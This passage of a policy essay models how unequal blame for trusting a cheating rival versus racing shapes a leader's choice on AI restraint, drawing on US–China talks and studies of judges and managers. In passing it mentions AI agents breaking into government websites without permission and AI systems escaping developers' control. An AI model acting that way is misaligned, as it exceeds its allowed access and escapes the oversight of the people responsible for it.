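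Bessent described the plan on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. However, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had only agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents, and that its scope was still unclear. It is also unclear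 whether officials held the separate round of talks due that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

China has made no promise to hold back on AI, so no American leader can yet be blamed for trusting one. Any claim about who would be blamed if a US–China agreement to restrain AI were broken is therefore an inference from other cases, such as those in this section.

The warning channel may be the first AI promise between the two countries that either could visibly break, but its terms are currently too vague for a breach to be clear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks an agent that enters websites without permission would be a likely reason for a warning. He says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be.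 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on grave physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would not meet that standard.

Suppose the channel does cover break-ins like the one in Australia, and an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's website. If its developer takes 83 days to report the incident, the White House cannot warn Beijing any sooner, even if it intends to be honest. Chinese investigators might find the agent's traces in the meantime and conclude that Washington had hidden the incident. The evidence of a violation would be ambiguous, and a Chinese official who had opposed the channel could cite it.

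## How far unequal blame could move a leader's choice

A leader has to decide whether to hold back when he can only estimate the chance that his rival will comply. Unequal blame changes how high that chance must be before he will risk holding back. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show by how much.

### The chance a leader needs

Let q be the chance that the rival complies. D is the harm if the government holds back and the rival cheats, and R is the harm from racing, whatever the rival does. There is no harm if both sides hold back. The leader's share of the blame is bD for the trust error and bR for racing, and his penalty is the harm multiplied by that share.

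If he holds back, the rival cheats with probability 1 − q, so his expected penalty is (1 − q) × bD × D. If he races, it is bR × R. A leader who wants only to keep his expected penalty low therefore holds back when

(1 − q) × bD × D < bR × R.

Dividing both sides by bD × D and rearranging gives

q > 1 − (bR × R) / (bD × D).

When the blame shares are equal, they cancel out. The leader then holds back whenever that does less expected harm to the country. If D is 100 and R is 40, he holds back only if the chance of compliance is above 60 per cent.

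| Case, with D = 100 and R = 40 | bD | bR | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors draw the same blame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Betrayal draws five times as much blame | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Racing harm becomes easier to trace | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| The public discovers only one defection in five | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Suppose betrayal draws five times as much blame per unit of harm as racing does, and the rival has an 80 per cent chance of complying. The expected harm is 20 if the leader holds back and 40 if he races. But he expects a penalty of 10 for holding back and only 4 for racing, so he races.

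Even a small inequality has a large effect. If betrayal draws twice as much blame as racing, the chance the leader needs rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Going from five times as much blame to ten times adds only 4 points, because a leader who already demands 92 per cent can't demand much more.

In the last row, the leader again needs only 60 per cent, because he expects most cheating to stay hidden. That is a bad reason to take the risk, since hidden cheating harms the country just as much as exposed cheating does.

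Better inspections can have the opposite drawback. They might make an agreement much safer for the country but do little to make signing it safer for the leader. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early, which halves D to 50, but the scandal is so public that bD rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The country would now do better to hold back whenever the chance of compliance is above 20 per cent. If bR is still 0.1, the leader needs that chance to be 90 per cent, barely less than before.

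The effect of unequal blame on the decision also depends on how harmful racing is. If R is only 5, the leader needs a 95 per cent chance of compliance to hold back when blame is equal and 99 per cent when betrayal draws five times as much blame, so the inequality hardly matters. If R is 100, the country should hold back however small the chance of compliance, but the leader facing unequal blame needs 80 per cent. His penalty for racing matches his penalty for being cheated only when R reaches 500, and by the formula he then holds back whatever the chance.

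### A disaster bigger than any penalty

That last result is too optimistic, because a leader can lose office only once. Suppose racing does an expected harm of 1,000. Holding back can do at most 100, so it does less expected harm at any value of q. But suppose also that the leader's worst possible penalty is losing office, which he counts as 50. He is sure to lose office if the rival cheats him. If racing ends in disaster, there is only a one in ten chance that voters will trace it to him in time, so his expected penalty is 5. He holds back only if q is above 1 − 5/50, or 0.90. If q is 0.85, he races, although racing does an expected harm of 1,000 and holding back only 15.

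This limits what follows from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a large enough danger makes pausing a state's best choice. They treat losing control of a superintelligence as a harm to both sides, whoever builds the system, and argue that governments and the public have come to see that harm as larger since 2023. A state suffers its full share of the harm, but its leader's penalty stops growing at some point, so experts could convince a president that the danger is ten times greater than he thought without making restraint any safer for his career.

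The capped penalty matters much less if he cares even slightly about the country. Suppose he counts a unit of harm to the country as a twentieth of a unit of harm to himself. Racing then counts as 55 units of harm to him, 5 from blame and 50 from concern for the country. Being cheated also counts as 55, with 50 from blame and 5 from concern. If he cares any more than that, he holds back no matter how likely the rival is to comply.

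Few leaders are so callous that a catastrophe would trouble them less than that. If a president races in such a case, he probably doesn't believe R is 1,000. For extreme dangers, persuading him that the danger is real may matter more than changing what voters would blame him for.

Unequal blame is harder to outweigh when the harms are moderate. If D = 100 and R = 40, as before, and betrayal draws five times as much blame, a leader who adds half the country's harm to his own penalty still needs a 76 per cent chance of compliance. If he adds all of it, he needs 71 per cent, 11 points more than the country's interest requires.

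Concern for his place in history could also make the leader more willing to hold back, since historians may learn from archives, long after he has left office, that the race was unnecessary. But they can condemn him for being gullible too. If this concern adds 0.1 to both blame shares, the chance he needs falls only from 92 to 87 per cent.

Fear for his life may also give him a selfish reason to avoid a race, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control could kill him along with everyone else. But if he holds back and the rival cheats, the rival's system could kill him too, so only the extra danger created by his own country's hurry counts against racing.

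### How strongly officials avoid blame

The formula includes penalties but no rewards. Suppose voters gave the leader credit worth 10 if an agreement held. He would then need a 77 per cent chance of compliance rather than 92 per cent. But if they also gave him 10 for racing, perhaps because it brings jobs and a visible lead, he would need 93 per cent.

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. He adds that politicians will give up control over a decision to avoid blame, even when keeping it would give them good chances to claim credit. If he is right, the hope of being remembered as a peacemaker will seldom outweigh a leader's fear of being blamed for trusting a rival who cheated.

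The closest measured parallel comes from criminal courts. Voters may learn that a judge was too lenient if a man she released commits another crime and appears on the evening news. They rarely learn that she was too harsh, because nearly all convicts claim that their punishment is too severe. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) therefore predicted that elected judges would become harsher as an election approached, whatever their own views. They tested this on 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent.

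Prison sentences got longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, depending on the statistical model. That is an average of about 1 to 1.5 months per case.

The increase before an election was largest in liberal districts, and even the most severe judges became harsher, by about two and a half months. These results fit better with judges fearing the one kind of mistake that voters can see than with judges simply being more lenient than voters and moving towards their wishes. In that second case, the increase should have been largest in conservative districts, where judges had furthest to move.

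Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) also found that sentences for serious offences rise by around 10 per cent between the beginning and the end of a judge's electoral cycle. That is a modest shift, and judges can make it by adding a few months to a sentence. A president usually has to accept or refuse an offer, so the same pressure would change his decision only if he were undecided.

The effect is also less common than these studies suggest. In *Rules Versus Norms*, Dippel and Poyker (2021) collected data from ten states and found statistically significant sentencing cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, which earlier researchers had studied. The best predictor of a cycle was whether sitting judges faced challengers. In Virginia, which appoints its judges, sentences did not rise before reappointment.

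This suggests that a president seeking a second term, who is sure to face an opponent, would feel the pressure strongly. A president in his second term cannot run again, so he may be freer to take a risk on a rival, though he might still worry about his party. The effect in Pennsylvania also weakened somewhat in judges' later terms. But judges can be blamed for a lenient sentence almost at once, whereas secret cheating may take years to come to light. So if signing an agreement is popular, a president might fear it less just before an election than just after one.

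Officials who never face voters also protect themselves. In *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), 950 managers in a German public administration reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. A decision was defensive if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation and chose one that protected him or her from possible consequences. The average was 2.5. About 80 per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said at least half of theirs were defensive.

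Artinger and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people may underreport such behaviour and superiors who feared bad results may not have passed the survey on. Even so, the managers reported that about three quarters of the decisions were not defensive, so a leader who thinks only of his penalty is an extreme case.

Managers whose teams reacted to failure by looking for someone to blame reported more defensive decisions. This is only a correlation, but a later experiment supports a causal link. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers and found that defensive choices became more common when people did not feel safe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

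A defensive choice can be risky. Artinger and colleagues mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying. Racing could be defensive in the same way, more dangerous for the country but easier for the leader to explain.

Public spirit doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models regulators who want to serve the public but also want to avoid criticism. They make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Data from American utility commissions were consistent with the model and did not support the rival theory that industry had captured the regulators.

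But leaders can fear more blame than they would receive. Politicians have long treated welfare cuts as electorally dangerous, yet *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) reports recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for them. A leader acts on the blame shares he expects. If he expects bD to be 0.5 when it is really 0.2, and bR is 0.1, he demands a 92 per cent chance of compliance when 80 per cent would be enough to protect him. Good polling could correct that mistake even if voters' views stayed the same.

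### When racing changes the rival

So far, racing has done the same harm whatever the rival would have done. But it probably does more additional harm when it provokes a rival that wanted restraint. Suppose racing does a harm of 80 if the rival would have complied and 40 if it would have cheated. Holding back then does less expected harm when

(1 − q) × 100 < q × 80 + (1 − q) × 40,

which is true when q is above 0.43. A leader with blame shares of 0.5 and 0.1 still needs 0.85. Both figures are lower than before, but the gap between them has grown from 32 points to 42, because only a tenth of the extra harm returns to the leader as blame.

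A refusal can also affect the next decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the race as a single choice, when it is really a series of moves. Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of complying this year, and the leader refuses its offer to protect himself. The rival concludes that the United States will never agree and starts preparing to cheat, so by next year the chance has fallen to 50 per cent. With the original harms of 100 and 40, refusing is now right for the country as well. The leader's successor could honestly say that the rival cannot be trusted, even though the first refusal helped to cause this.

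### Blame shares can change

Nobody has measured either blame share for AI, and even the direction of the inequality is uncertain. If racing drew twice as much blame as betrayal, with bR at 0.4 and bD at 0.2, a leader would hold back with only a 20 per cent chance that the rival would comply. Unequal blame would make him too trusting, because restraint starts to serve the country only at 60 per cent. The survey experiment with four stories about a Chinese AI system would help to settle this, especially since the formula depends only on the ratio between the shares.

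The ratio may also change over time. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* finds that American asbestos policy was consistent with a model in which Congress moves between claiming credit and avoiding blame as conditions change, including how the public sees a danger. If voters came to see hurried AI development as they now see asbestos, a president who had boasted about speed might try to distance himself from it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But that poll didn't measure blame, so bR may not have risen.

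Politicians can also change the shares deliberately. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes one method, in which leaders of both parties negotiate in private and then defend the result together. If a joint agreement on AI cut bD from 0.5 to 0.25, the president would need an 84 per cent chance of compliance instead of 92 per cent. But each party's leaders would have to persuade their own legislators. That is difficult for a party that has spent years attacking its opponents as soft on China, because signing would make it look hypocritical.

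Another method is to let unelected experts decide. Several American commissions chose which military bases to close, and their lists took effect unless Congress voted to reject them. A commission could also judge whether a rival's offer on AI was safe enough to accept. Weaver warns that this works best when the parties broadly agree on the goal and mainly need protection from angry voters. Congress rarely hands over such power on issues that deeply divide it.

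Negotiators could also write the agreement so that American restraint ended automatically if the rival shut inspectors out. The president would have less to explain after a betrayal, and developers could return to work sooner, which would reduce D as well as bD. But politicians can switch off an automatic rule when it becomes inconvenient. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts before elections, and a president who had staked his reputation on an agreement might be tempted to give the rival more time.
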